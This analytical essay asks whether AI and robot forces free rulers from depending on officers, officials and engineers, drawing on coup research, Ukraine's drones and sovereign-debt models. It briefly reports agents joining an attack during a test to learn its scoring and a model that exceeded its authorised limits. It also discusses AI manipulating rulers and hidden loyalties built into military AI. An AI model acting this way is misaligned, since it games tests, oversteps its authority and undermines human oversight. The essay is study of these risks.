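| Administration | Collect taxes, keep records, enforce rules, run elections | Work slowly, apply orders selectively, leak, resign | The discretion in carrying out orders, and the witnesses to them |

An army can end a regime within days by refusing to defend it, as Romania's did to Ceauşescu's in 1989. If he had had machines that obeyed him, the army's refusal would not have left him undefended. The machines would not have calmed the protesters, and nobody can know whether he would have survived, but the people who arrested him would have needed another way past his forces.

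Refusal is hard to organise, and automation may help a ruler exploit that difficulty well before it can replace a whole army. Tom Davidson, interviewed in August 2025 for the AI-risk podcast AXRP (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*), drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and be on the winning side, so plotters seize radio stations to convince them that everyone else has already joined. A tenth of an army can win if the rest do nothing because they are unsure of one another.

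Davidson applies this logic to robot forces. He thinks it would be enough for 10 per cent of them to be secretly loyal to one man if the other 90 per cent stayed inactive in a constitutional crisis. But he accepts that a third of an army would lose to the other two-thirds if those two-thirds knew they were on the same side.

Replacing ordinary soldiers with machines also weakens the officers above them. A general can threaten a ruler because colonels and soldiers will follow him, or will at least not stop him. If the machines take orders directly from the ruler, the general may still receive spoils such as his rank, house and salary, but he no longer shares power because he commands nothing he could use against the ruler.

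This result depends on how the army arranges command over the machines. Forethought suggests giving lower-ranking officers their own small groups of autonomous weapons, so that a senior commander would need human subordinates to use a large force. Alternatively, large groups of weapons could require several people's approval before acting. Either rule would preserve officers' sanctions even in an army with no human infantry. Davidson and his co-authors wrote these proposals for democracies, and an autocrat who wanted to be free of his officers would have no reason to adopt them.

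Even in a democracy, robot soldiers may not have to check whether an order is legal before following it, since armies have never required this of drones. Davidson says on AXRP that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect one another to be, which makes it very hard for a president to enlist them in an illegal takeover. But he thinks robot soldiers programmed to follow the president might be lawful as the text stands, although he believes they would violate the intention behind it.

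The police deal with opponents daily, so their sanctions are usually smaller and harder to see. A policeman can warn a suspect, ignore a meeting or refuse to fire at a demonstration. Davidson imagines a president with a robot army who sends drones to clear a protest that soldiers would not have cleared for him. He expects the drones would send people home and probably not shoot them, because the president would still want to look legitimate. The comment on Roff's post makes the similar point that robots need less protection than officers, so a government could rely more on non-lethal force and give protesters fewer powerful images to rally around.

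Officials can delay an order they dislike or make it public. In October 1973, the American attorney general and his deputy resigned instead of carrying out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Forethought cites this episode, known as the Saturday Night Massacre, as an example of officials refusing an instruction they thought unethical. A third official then dismissed the prosecutor, but the resignations showed the public that two senior members of Nixon's government would not take part. Replacing officials with obedient software would remove both the delay and the public warning.

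AI would also let the ruler use legal powers that governments often leave idle for lack of staff. Cheap AI labour could enforce every rule against the opponents he chose. A tax office that can audit only a few hundred people a year could audit every known critic. The ruler's allies in Boix and Svolik's model would then face a higher penalty for a failed revolt.

Soldiers who control all the weapons may still need other people. Davidson mentions Ghana, where a military government faced such widespread dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic regime. To govern well, the soldiers needed people in many other positions to cooperate. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI might replace those people too. Until it did, a ruler with robot soldiers and human tax collectors would be in a similar position to the Ghanaian officers. The ruler could threaten the tax collectors more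 easily than before, but frightened officials can still hide information and work badly.

Tax collectors would lose leverage if the ruler found income elsewhere. Governments that rely on oil or mineral revenue are often less accountable, because they do not depend on taxing their citizens. Forethought suggests that a government able to raise huge revenues from AI companies might become less accountable too.

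### Taking power, keeping it and paying for it

*AI-Enabled Coups* claims that a few people could seize power, that a few people could hold it, and that whoever held it could then discard those who had helped. These three claims are easy to confuse.

A few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when they could keep other forces from intervening, according to a Forethought report that counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. The report describes ways in which a plotter might need no battalions. He might exploit a badly designed chain of command, build a hidden loyalty into military AI, hack robots that the army has already deployed, or secretly build drones in automated factories. These scenarios are hypothetical. Davidson thinks a head of state could succeed simply by having military robots that obeyed him. He calls it "basically unclear" whether someone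 could succeed through exclusive access to powerful AI, without placing loyal systems in the army or government.

The claim that AI would let a few people hold power is larger than the claim that it would let them seize it, because it has to cover years of ordinary government. Forethought argues that strikes and civil disobedience might stop working once AI could replace the strikers, and that coup leaders might then stay in power indefinitely. For that to happen, AI would have to be able to run an economy as well as an army, whereas the Ghanaian officers could run only an army.

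The claim about rewards matters most for a ruler's promises. Forethought writes that a new ruler could replace "even loyal coup supporters" with AI systems, which would leave him free to act entirely as he wished. But the ability to discard his supporters does not establish that he would want to. That conclusion also requires assuming, as the formal models do, that he values the spoils more than anything his supporters could still give him. Davidson's example suggests that they might still give him their acceptance. In it, a president with a robot army limits his use of force because it helps him if people continue to accept his leadership.

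Supporters would be worst off if a ruler needed many people to take power but few to keep it. He would have to recruit them with promises he would later have no need to honour, which is an extreme form of the commitment problem. The danger would be smaller if he could seize power almost alone but could not govern alone, because he would still have to find officials after the takeover and keep them willing to work.

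### Losing leverage without a coup

Supporters might also become dispensable without anyone seizing power. Rose Hadshar described this possibility in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. Staging a coup, invading a country or running Amazon now takes a great many willing people, and she expects that need to disappear. Companies and governments with the best AI would pull ahead of the rest. Inside them, AI systems loyal to a few people at the top might replace employees, and one faction might defeat the others.

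She thinks this could happen in the United States while elections continued. In her illustration, party insiders use biased AI systems to choose candidates who suit the large technology companies. Almost nobody has a job, so candidates compete over the size of state payments, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A small group decides foreign policy and investment, and influences what people believe. Citizens in this scenario receive a generous share of the spoils but can no longer defend it.

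A gradual change of this kind would be especially hard for supporters to resist, because no single event, such as a cancelled congress or the arrest of a respected colleague, would prompt them to act together. If a ministry loses 5 per cent of its staff to software each year, no single year's cuts look like a broken promise. After 14 years, fewer than half the posts remain, and the officials who might have gone on strike together have left one group at a time.

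Hadshar also raises the possibility that AI systems might one day enforce agreements in perpetuity, though she says it is unclear whether the technology will ever allow it. She is thinking of powerful states that divide the world's resources between them, but the same technology might let a ruler make binding promises to his officers by handing enforcement to a system he could not override. The officers would then have an independent enforcer, which autocracies lack, provided they could make him accept it while they still had some leverage.

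She says she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI never improved beyond its level at the time, and that the concentration she fears would be far more extreme than any in history. Nearly everyone would lose from it, including some of today's elite, so they might organise to prevent it, and AI tools could make that easier. She does not rely on this, because people have often failed to act sensibly when so much was at stake.

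### The same argument applied to citizens

Rulers have also made bargains with whole populations, and the historical evidence on these is richer. Moritz von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams* (2026), presented at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, examines why elites ever gave ordinary people a share of power and whether automation would remove the reason. Von Knebel reviewed research in political science, economics, international relations and security studies, grouped its explanations for democracy, and examined the evidence for each group. He then collected forecasts about AI to judge which explanations would still apply, and used these to work out possible routes to autocracy. He gives no search terms or rules for selecting studies, so readers cannot check what he left out.

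He finds three main explanations for the rise of democracy. Economic growth often reduced inequality and made wealth easier to move abroad, so the rich had less to fear from voters who wanted redistribution. Governments needed mass armies and the taxes to pay for them, and extended rights in return; most universal suffrage laws in Europe came around the time of major wars. Industry needed educated workers, which gave workers bargaining power and elites a reason to pay for schools.

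The military explanation resembles the bargain between a ruler and his officers. According to research that von Knebel cites, the vote was the most credible way for elites to promise redistribution to the people they asked to risk their lives. Elites could easily have broken a promise to pay soldiers after the war, but the vote gave soldiers some means of enforcing it.

Von Knebel discusses three explanations for why democracies last, which are economic performance, success in war, and better use of information in decisions. He thinks the information advantage is the most likely to disappear, because AI could let an autocrat process the amounts of data that overwhelmed Soviet planners. Democracies might also lose their military advantages, since automated weapons do not depend on motivated soldiers.

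He forecasts two routes to autocracy. On the economic route, automation raises inequality, elites have more to lose from redistribution, and they no longer need workers. They may still provide basic services, as the Gulf monarchies do, and he thinks such autocracies might be the most stable. On the military route, rulers stop needing mass armies while surveillance and repression become cheaper. He considers the economic threat greater, with military automation contributing, but doesn't estimate how likely either route is.

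His caveats matter for the claim that rulers will soon need nobody. He thinks drones are unlikely to replace all human defence workers in the near term, and he accepts that autonomous weapons might spread to groups outside government, which would give elites a reason to appease the public again. He also warns that modern democracy is young, so the samples are small and many other factors could explain the patterns.

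Von Knebel doubts that elites' fear of being overthrown was the driving force behind modern democracy, which conflicts with the view that power-sharing rests on fear. He cites the weak correlation between democracy and a heavily armed population. But gun ownership is a poor measure of that fear, since strikes and mutinies can bring down a government without privately owned guns. He himself cites research that explains the extension of the vote in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany as an attempt to prevent widespread unrest. Whether or not fear was the stronger motive, elites were responding to the public's ability to harm them or withhold cooperation.

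## The view that rulers will always need someone

One objection to the collapse argument is that machines need people to build, repair and direct them, and those people can refuse or leave. A ruler who replaced his army with robots would depend on engineers instead of officers, and he would have to keep his promises to the engineers. The objection is probably right that no ruler in the near future could govern alone, but that doesn't make his present supporters safe. A ruler who depends on engineers need not keep his promises to generals unless the engineers would punish him for breaking them.

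### What machines were doing by late 2026

Ukraine is a democracy, but its war with Russia is probably the best-documented case of an army replacing soldiers with machines. By February 2026 machines increasingly held Ukraine's front line, as Livingstone reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026). The Defence Ministry counted 31,398 missions by ground robots in October, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Units earn points towards equipment for each mission they log, so they have good reason to log every one, but better record-keeping is unlikely to explain a fourfold rise.

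Most of these robots carry supplies. In the units that use them most, about 19 of every 20 tasks are deliveries or evacuations, according to Farr's blog article *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (2026), which draws on ministry data and a study by the Kyiv policy analyst Lesia Bidochko. The commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps wants unmanned systems to replace about a third of his front-line troops by the end of 2026. He told Reuters that infantry now performs about a tenth of the tasks it did before drones became widespread. Mint's *Unmanned frontline* (2026), which relays the Reuters report, adds that poor mobility and limited production keep human troops essential for many tasks.

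The retired Australian general Mick Ryan expected in 2018 that ground forces would use tens of thousands of robots by the middle of the century, and he now thinks events have moved faster than that. In *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, Ryan (2026) calls the fighting in Ukraine the first generation of robotic ground combat, in which robots work alongside soldiers and conventional equipment. An autocrat whose army had reached this stage would still need officers to hold his capital, and those officers could still refuse to send out their men.

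Police forces and armies also use AI to decide whom to look for. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, examined six surveillance, policing and military systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They relied on public sources about often secretive programmes and acknowledge gaps. They found that, under both democratic and autocratic governments, users complied so weakly with the rules for human oversight that the oversight had little effect. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told The Economist that people still pull the trigger in war but AI increasingly selects the targets, according to Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial*, a Romanian report of the interview. An official who approves whatever the software proposes no longer uses his power to refuse.

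After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the headscarf law. In January 2026 millions of people still protested, in all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Cameras could not clear the streets, so the regime still needed men who would shoot, including some from abroad.

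In administration, China's Health Code automated a great many decisions during the covid pandemic. Software gave each person a green, yellow or red status, which could determine whether they were free to travel, enter public places or leave home. In 2022 local officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of depositors at troubled rural banks red to stop them travelling to a protest. The officials needed fewer policemen because nobody had to intercept the depositors at a station. But whoever could change the settings gained a power that the central government did not fully control.

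### Why prediction still takes people

Anastasopoulos and Lian think that better technology will not free a ruler from depending on others. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If the ruler lowers it, he catches more plotters but also harasses more innocent people, who resent it. They call this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma. In their example, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would find nearly all ten and wrongly flag about 10,000 others.

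The ruler must then decide whether to let the software act on its own alarms. If he does, about a thousand innocent people suffer for every plotter he catches. If officials check each alarm first, he again needs a large staff and loses much of the speed he wanted. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autonomy trade-off. It is the best part of the case that rulers will continue to depend on people, because the officials who check alarms can delay, leak and warn suspects just as policemen can.

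People also change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for. They use coded language or leave their phones at home, so past data become a poor guide to current plots. Officials distort the data as well, reporting calm when the ruler demands stability and threats when he demands vigilance.

Anastasopoulos and Lian see China's sudden retreat from its zero-covid policy as an example of the dilemma. Local officials enforced lockdowns rigidly for almost three years, until protests broke out in several cities in November 2022. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules, while the authorities detained or pressured some protesters. Economic strain also pushed the government to relent, so the episode does not isolate the effect of surveillance. But it suggests that tools designed to find individuals help less against a crowd with a shared grievance.

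They write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of false alarms, but a more accurate system would. With one false alarm for every 10,000 people instead of every 100, the same scan would flag about 100 innocent people, and a small office could check them all. Evasion and false reporting are harder to fix with better technology.

The dilemma also protects supporters much less than it protects the public. Suppose a ruler watches 2,000 senior officers and officials, and 20 of them are plotting. The original 99 per cent system would flag nearly all 20 plotters and about 20 loyal people. The ruler could investigate all 40, and a ruthless one might arrest them all. Plotters may make up a much larger share of the court than of the whole population, and the ruler already has a file on everyone at court. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works better on people the state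 already suspects. Officers would take precautions too, but they could not hide among millions of strangers.

### Engineers have their own interests

The people who maintain the machines have the most direct way to punish a ruler. They can refuse to repair or update the machines, leave the country, or build in a hidden off switch. Farr advises armies to buy repair capacity and common technical standards before they buy armed robots, because a robot force depends heavily on the system around it. Maintainers, like the remote operators who might replace riot police, would be few, and losing them would hurt the ruler. A few hundred of them could also agree on a strike more easily than tens of thousands of soldiers could.

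They would lose something by using that leverage for anyone else. In the first numerical example, supporters whose withdrawal cut the ruler's chance of holding power by 40 points could secure at most 36 out of 100 from a ruler with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose only the engineers can now do that much damage. Even if they were certain to strike whenever he cheated either them or the generals, he would honour promises worth at most 36 in total, because he could cheat both groups at once and suffer only one strike. Anything the generals received would therefore reduce what the engineers could secure for themselves. If the engineers had only a one in ten chance of striking on the generals' behalf, the generals could count on 3.6 at most.

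Engineers might still strike to defend the generals if they feared being discarded next. They would have seen how the ruler treats people he no longer needs, and machines that can replace officials might one day maintain themselves too. But a strike would risk their salaries and perhaps their lives now to avert a danger that might be years away, and each engineer would have to trust the others to join.

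Generals would be much safer if they controlled the machines' maintenance themselves, because they could withhold it if the ruler broke the old promises to them. In Ukraine, almost every brigade has its own ground-robot company or battalion, so commanders of ordinary units also command robots, much as Forethought recommends for democracies.

### Suppliers and foreign states

Few rulers could produce all their own chips, AI models and electricity. Their suppliers could stop the machines at very different speeds. A power cut might work within hours, but power stations are usually in the ruler's own territory, where he can seize them. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers could cut off access almost at once. An embargo on chips would work slowly, because the chips the ruler already had would keep running.

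*Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that governments can also find it increasingly difficult to remove private technology suppliers from public services, and that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable to this as democracies. It recounts that in 2021 the chief technology officer of Palantir, an American company that sells data software to governments, said the company's mission was to become "the US government's central operating system". An autocrat could not easily cheat a company that had achieved this in his own government.

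A company that supplies a ruler's automated systems would use its position to get higher prices, longer contracts or favourable laws. It would have no stake in whether a police chief kept his house and salary, and the ruler may have bought the system partly to save that salary. The company would defend the police chief only if he was useful to its business, for example because he chose which systems the police bought.

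Foreign states may have better reasons to protect particular people. According to Sakshi's *భవిష్యత్తులో డిజిటల్ బానిస రాజ్యాలు*, an Indian report in Telugu, Harari warns that a country relying completely on another country's AI would lose its independence, since the foreign power could stop or alter its systems at the press of a button. A government with that power might insist that the ruler keep a friendly general in his post. But this would protect only that government's friends, and the ruler would have good grounds for treating them as foreign agents. Whether foreign governments would punish him simply for breaking his word is a question about reputation.

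Foreign help can also make a ruler less dependent on his own supporters. In Iran, foreign militias fought for the regime, and their members are less likely than local police to have relatives among the protesters.

### Rivals with machines of their own

The calculations from Myerson's model already allowed for rivals with machines, and the war in Ukraine shows what such a contest can look like. Ukraine sent 28 armed robots and no soldiers against Russian lines, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Something similar could happen inside a regime whose army, interior ministry and palace guard each had its own machines. A minister who controlled one of these forces could threaten a coup, as ministers with troops can today, and would mostly use the threat to protect himself and his own men.

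Old supporters could still gain from this rivalry, even if no one meant to protect them, because a ruler who could not count on winning with machines alone would have to pay people to fight for him.

How much the ruler would pay depends on how much people improve his chance of winning once both sides are fighting with machines. Captains who raised that chance from 50 to 90 per cent could hold him to a promise of 53 out of 100. By the same formula, captains who raised it only to 55 per cent could hold him to about 7. Ukrainian robots still work closely with soldiers, so people probably add a good deal at present.

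### Rulers who cannot check their own systems

Harari sees another danger in replacing officials with AI. In *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview with the Romanian news site SpotMedia, he says that subordinates have usually been the biggest threat to autocrats, which fits Svolik's count of leaders removed by insiders. A ruler who gave AI too much power might escape that threat but become the AI's puppet. Harari thinks dictatorships are much more exposed to this than democracies. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president could still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. In an authoritarian system, it would only have to manipulate "a single paranoid individual".

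Harari draws this analogy with human courtiers but does not explain why an AI system would seek power. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how one could gain power without seeking it. Whoever chooses what a ruler reads and drafts his decisions gains much of the power to govern, even if the ruler keeps the final say. After the An Lushan Rebellion, a civil war in eighth-century China, the Tang emperors found their civil service too slow and used palace eunuchs to send military orders. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and their office became more powerful than the chancellor's. Niu thinks software that ranks documents and writes drafts could gain similar influence, because approving a polished draft is easier than checking the records behind it.

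Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures in more capable and more digitised states. Officials in these states may deal with failures out of public sight, or the states may make fewer mistakes.

AI agents do not yet obey reliably enough for a ruler to ignore the risk of disobedience. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 700 agents run by OpenAI had joined an attack on another company during a test, apparently to find out how the test was scored. In September, OpenAI shelved a newer model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

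Disobedient machines would not necessarily help the old supporters. Niu's earliest case is the Qin court, where the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with Zhao Gao to please him, and he later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. A courtier who controls what the ruler hears has most to fear from others the ruler might believe. Software could shut out honest officials without any such motive, by ranking their reports so low that the ruler never read them.

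A ruler might keep some people to check the reports from his automated systems. A governor could visit a district that the software had classified as calm, and an officer could count the drones in a depot. The ruler would be less safe without these checks, so the people who made them could punish him for breaking a promise by refusing to work. But he would not need many of them, and he would probably choose people with no troops of their own.

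### A smaller circle is enough

Under the collapse argument, a ruler's promises to his old supporters fail even if he still needs some people, as long as those people are few and would not punish him for cheating the rest.

The Securitate, Ceauşescu's secret police, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers at its height, according to Harari, and still could not follow everyone all the time. Suppose a ruler scans all of his 20 million subjects every week, and each official can check five alarms a day for 250 days a year. If the weekly scan wrongly flags one person in 100, he would need about 8,300 officials to check the alarms, but if it wrongly flags one in 10,000, he would need about 83. The calculation leaves out patrols and arrests, and it assumes that officials must check each week's alarms afresh. Even 8,300 officials would be about a fifth of the number of Securitate agents,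 not counting the informers.

The 83 might have a very secure bargain, because they could easily learn how the ruler treated each of them and he could not easily replace them all at once. He would still be sharing power, as the view that rulers will always need someone predicts, but not with the thousands of agents he had dismissed.

A small circle is also dangerous for the ruler, because a few engineers who could shut down his forces might threaten to do so to remove him. That gives him a reason to keep some of the old supporters as a counterweight. If human soldiers guarded his data centres, their officers could stop a plot by the engineers or let it succeed, so he would have to pay them enough to keep them loyal. Officers who commanded only machines that the engineers controlled could not stop such a plot.

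## The view that reputation keeps rulers to their word

A ruler may keep paying a general he no longer needs because other people can see how he treats the general. Myerson takes this idea from Xenophon's *Education of Cyrus*, an ancient Greek account of how Cyrus the Great founded the Persian Empire. In it, Cyrus became a great leader by cultivating a reputation for rewarding his captains generously after a victory. The captains had already given their help by then, but the men he wanted to recruit next could see what they had received for it.

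Myerson's captains foresee how a leader will treat them, so a leader who could cheat old supporters without discouraging new ones would never have recruited the old ones. If reputation works this way, an old supporter needs no power of his own over the ruler, because he is safe as long as the ruler still needs to recruit new supporters.

In *The paradox of power*, Mechanick (2026) makes a similar case for governments in general. He argues that people prefer to deal with someone who keeps promises even when keeping them hurts, so that person gets more done in the long run. His main example is the English Crown. In 1604–5 it raised £111,891 through a forced loan, nominally for one year, and at the end of 1609 it still owed £20,363. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688 gave Parliament control of public money, the Crown could borrow far more, at much lower cost, and it won a major war against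 France.

The example shows how valuable a good reputation can be to a ruler, but it is weaker evidence that wanting one makes him keep his word. The Stuart kings paid late for decades, partly because they could force people to lend. Mechanick himself says the later promises were credible because the country had just removed a king, which clearly threatened the next one.

### What an audience can enforce

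Call the people whose opinion matters to the ruler his audience. They bring him A a year in work, loans or trade, after he has paid them. He also owes B a year to supporters he no longer needs, who can do nothing to him. If he stops paying them, he saves B this year and every later year. With probability x, the audience decides that he cannot be trusted and leaves for good from next year. He does better by paying if

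B ≤ δxA

If δ is 0.9 and the audience is worth 8 a year to the ruler, he will honour a promise of up to 7.2 when the audience is certain to leave if he breaks it. If the audience has only a one in four chance of leaving, the limit is 1.8. For him to honour a promise of 30, the audience would have to be certain to leave and worth more than 33 a year.

The formula assumes that the audience decides only once whether to leave. If the breach gave it a one in four chance of leaving each year, the limit would be 5.5 instead of 1.8. Withholding a pension every month might prompt the audience to reconsider repeatedly, while a single mass dismissal would probably draw attention only once.

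Automation affects both sides of the inequality, because each supporter it replaces leaves the audience and becomes someone the ruler would like to stop paying. Suppose the ruler has ten army corps, each of which costs 3 a year and is worth 6 to him until machines can do its work. The officers work partly for his promise to keep paying them after that, so all the corps still working will leave if he breaks it.

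When machines have replaced four corps, he owes those four 12 a year. The other six bring him 18 after their pay, so the limit is 16.2 and he keeps the promise. When machines replace the fifth, he owes 15 and the limit drops to 13.5, so he stops paying all five and lets the others go. Officers who can see the fifth replacement coming have little reason to trust the promise even while he is keeping it.

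### Who is left to impress

When a ruler breaks a promise to supporters he no longer needs, his remaining staff are the closest witnesses, but the people he needs most may learn the least from it. An engineer who can shut down the ruler's machines relies on that power for protection, and probably already assumed that the ruler would cheat people who could not hurt him. A recruit without such power has more to learn, but he can protect himself by asking to be paid in advance.

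Myerson calculates what a bad reputation would cost a leader who deals with each captain separately. To win a new captain's confidence, the leader must pay him in advance a sum equal to his yearly pay divided by the yearly rate of challenges. If the pay is 3 a year and a challenge comes once every five years, the advance is 15, or five years' pay. A ruler who cheated ten old captains would save 30 a year. If he then needed only two new recruits, one year's savings would cover both advances. A bad reputation therefore costs a ruler much less when he has to hire a few technicians than when he has to raise an army.

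Investors' position is more like that of Cyrus's captains. A company cannot move a mine once it has built it, so it has to judge beforehand whether the ruler will keep his word. If he wants new mines every year, he has to convince new companies every year that he will. But they may care little how he treats his generals, provided he has always paid companies.

Foreign governments want to know whether a ruler will keep treaties, and his treatment of his own officers is weak evidence of that. Some would welcome the removal of a general hostile to them. A ruler may also care about the example he sets for possible successors. If he retires or loses power, he will be a person nobody needs, so he may keep his promises to people he no longer needs in the hope that his successor will do the same, though the successor would be free not to. Reliable machines would make him less afraid of overthrow,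 but he would still grow old.

### A country with money in the bank

Economists have studied a similar problem in sovereign debt, the money that governments borrow. Lenders have little legal recourse when a government stops paying. One explanation of why governments repay anyway is that defaulting would make it harder to borrow again. Bulow and Rogoff (1989) reject this explanation in *Sovereign Debt*. They argue that, under fairly general conditions, only the direct sanctions available to creditors can support lending to small countries, and a reputation for repayment cannot.

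Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe prove a simple version of this in a 1997 article in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Quarterly Review*. For example, a government can invest 1 every second year in a project that returns 1.5 a year later. It has no money, so it borrows the 1 and repays 1.11, which leaves it 0.39 each time.

Suppose the government defaults after one harvest and keeps the whole 1.5. It spends 0.6 and deposits 0.9 with a foreign banker, who accepts deposits from anyone and honours them. A year later the deposit has grown to 1, which pays for the next project. The government now has 0.6 to spend every second year instead of 0.39. Because it never has to borrow again, the threat of losing credit does not deter it from defaulting, however patient it is.

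The general proof is based on the moment when the debt is largest in present value. From then on, the government would pay its lenders more than it received from them, so it can come out ahead by defaulting at that moment and saving what it would have repaid.

A ruler is in a similar position once his machines work. His supporters helped him earlier, and he has been repaying them with salaries and posts. Automated force serves as his deposit. He can stop the salaries, spend part of the money on machines, and use them against the next challenger. If the machines fight as well as his men did and cost less than he owes, he no longer needs anyone's trust.

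But the government in this example can rely completely on its banker. Kehoe and Cole (1994), in *The Role of Institutions in Reputation Models of Sovereign Debt*, show that whether reputation can support debt depends on whether bankers can themselves default on what they owe governments. Some suppliers of automated force could similarly fail a ruler. A company that runs his AI on its own computers can stop serving him, and its willingness to continue may depend on his record. Robots that run on chips in his own depots are much more like money in a safe account.

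The parallel also fails where the ruler needs something that machines cannot supply. A government can use bank deposits in place of loans because both provide money. An automated army doesn't bring in foreign investment or find new oil, and the ruler may still need a reputation for keeping his word to get those.

### When distrust spreads

Cole and Kehoe (1998), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, reply that the standard models of reputation are partial, because in them a government that cheats its lenders loses only the lenders' trust. If people who see it cheat in one relationship also distrust it in others, reputation can support large debts.

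The Minneapolis Fed article accepts Bulow and Rogoff's claim that lending cannot rest on a reputation among lenders alone, but rejects the claim that only direct sanctions can make governments repay. It adds a workforce to the example. Suppose the government employs one unit of labour, which produces 1.5 a year, and pays a wage of 1 after the work is done. If it breaks its contract with either lenders or workers, nobody will lend to it or work for it again. Cheating both would save it 2.11, of which 1.11 is owed to lenders and 1 to workers. From the next year, however, it would lose the 0.5 a year that it made from labour, which is worth 4.5 today at a discount factor of 0.9, so it repays.

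If the workforce shrinks to 0.3 units, the government saves 1.41 by cheating everyone and loses only 1.35, so it defaults. The same reasoning, applied to retired generals instead of lenders, is the best argument that they could be safe without any power of their own. But they would be safe only because cheating them would make the people still working for the ruler distrust him, and they would lose that protection if machines replaced those people too, as may happen.

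The second relationship has to keep producing benefits if it is to hold a ruler to his word. Adding another group of lenders would not help, because it would double both what the government saves by defaulting and what it loses. A relationship whose value eventually runs out, such as a project by several countries to build a single space station, would not help either. Building an automated army may be such a project. While the work lasts, the ruler needs thousands of engineers who trust him, but afterward he needs only those who maintain the machines.

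In the workforce example, distrust need not spread. If workers cared only about their own wages, they would keep working after the government cheated its lenders, so the government would default. To explain why distrust might spread, Cole and Kehoe assume a tiny chance that the government is honest, meaning that breaking any contract hurts it directly. They also limit the game to a fixed number of periods. A single breach then proves that the government is not honest, and neither lenders nor workers will trust it again. The government will therefore keep both contracts or break both.

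Dismissing a general may not prove so clearly that a ruler is dishonest. Engineers might think that even an honest ruler would dismiss generals whose jobs had disappeared, especially if he had never publicly promised to keep them. In that case x, the chance that the audience leaves, is well below 1.

### What lenders have done

The historical evidence on sovereign debt supports the reputation view better than Bulow and Rogoff's argument would suggest. *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default* (Tomz and Wright, 2012) reports that of 16 governments in default between 1820 and 1870, only Greece borrowed again before settling, and it needed guarantees from England, France and Russia. In 1872 lenders charged recent defaulters more than 25 per cent, new borrowers and governments that had defaulted longer ago more than 8 per cent, and those with good records about 5.5 per cent.

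These figures would be weaker evidence for the reputation view if creditors' navies had enforced repayment, as some scholars believe they did until the early twentieth century. Tomz disagrees, arguing that creditor governments generally neither used nor threatened force on behalf of bondholders. He points out that investors also lent to countries that nobody could have forced to repay, and that creditors backed by strong armed forces were repaid no more reliably than others.

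Trade does fall after some defaults, but one study found that it falls more with non-creditor countries than with creditors, which is hard to explain as a sanction. Most models of lost credit and sanctions, when fitted to data, also cannot easily account for government debts above 10 per cent of national income, yet the debts of 72 low- and middle-income countries peaked at more than 60 per cent of national income in 1987.

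Lenders eventually return to defaulters, though. Since 1820, 107 borrowers have defaulted 251 times, and Ecuador, Mexico, Uruguay and Venezuela have each defaulted at least eight times. By one estimate, defaulters since 1970 have taken 4.7 years on average to return to the market, and more recently 2.9. If an audience worth 8 a year were certain to leave but came back after 4.7 years, the largest promise it could enforce would fall from 7.2 to about 2.8. If it came back after 2.9 years, the largest promise would be 1.9. By a stricter measure of access, half of defaulters were still shut out seven years after the default ended, and an absence that long would put the largest promise at about 3.8.

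Lenders also do not appear to charge defaulters more as punishment. Investors in emerging-market debt earned about as much between 1970 and 2000 as they would have on American government bonds, so the higher interest seems only to have covered the higher risk. A ruler who cheated his generals might likewise still get loans, at slightly higher interest.

All this evidence is about broken promises to lenders. Tomz and Wright say few researchers have tested whether a government that breaks its word in one relationship loses trust in others. A bondholder who doesn't receive an interest payment knows that the government has cheated him, but he may never hear what it had promised a general. Tomz also finds that investors change their opinion of a government when it acts contrary to their expectations, so an autocrat whom they already expect to purge his officers would lose little of their trust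 by doing it.

### Reputations that fade

Lenders take excuses into account. Half of the countries that had suffered a natural disaster regained access to credit within three years of defaulting. A ruler who wants to stop paying a general can also give an excuse, such as a charge of corruption, and outsiders may be unable to check it.

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson 2003, published in *Econometrica* in 2004) analyses a long-lived player who faces a series of others, each of whom deals with him once. They cannot see what he does, only signals that are sometimes misleading, and they do not know whether he always behaves well or is an ordinary player who does what benefits him. The paper proves that the others eventually learn that an ordinary player is ordinary, and that he cannot forever keep a reputation for behaviour he would have no reason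 to keep up if everyone knew what he was like.

Suppose recruits are 99 per cent sure that their ruler is honest. Whenever a senior officer leaves, they see him either retire comfortably or be disgraced. Under an honest ruler, one officer in ten deserves disgrace and gets it. Under a ruler who occasionally cheats, two in ten are disgraced. A single disgrace lowers the recruits' confidence only from 99 to 98 per cent, so each act of cheating barely damages the ruler's reputation and he has every reason to continue. But if a fifth of departures end in disgrace, confidence falls to about 54 per cent after 100 departures and about 1 per cent after 200.

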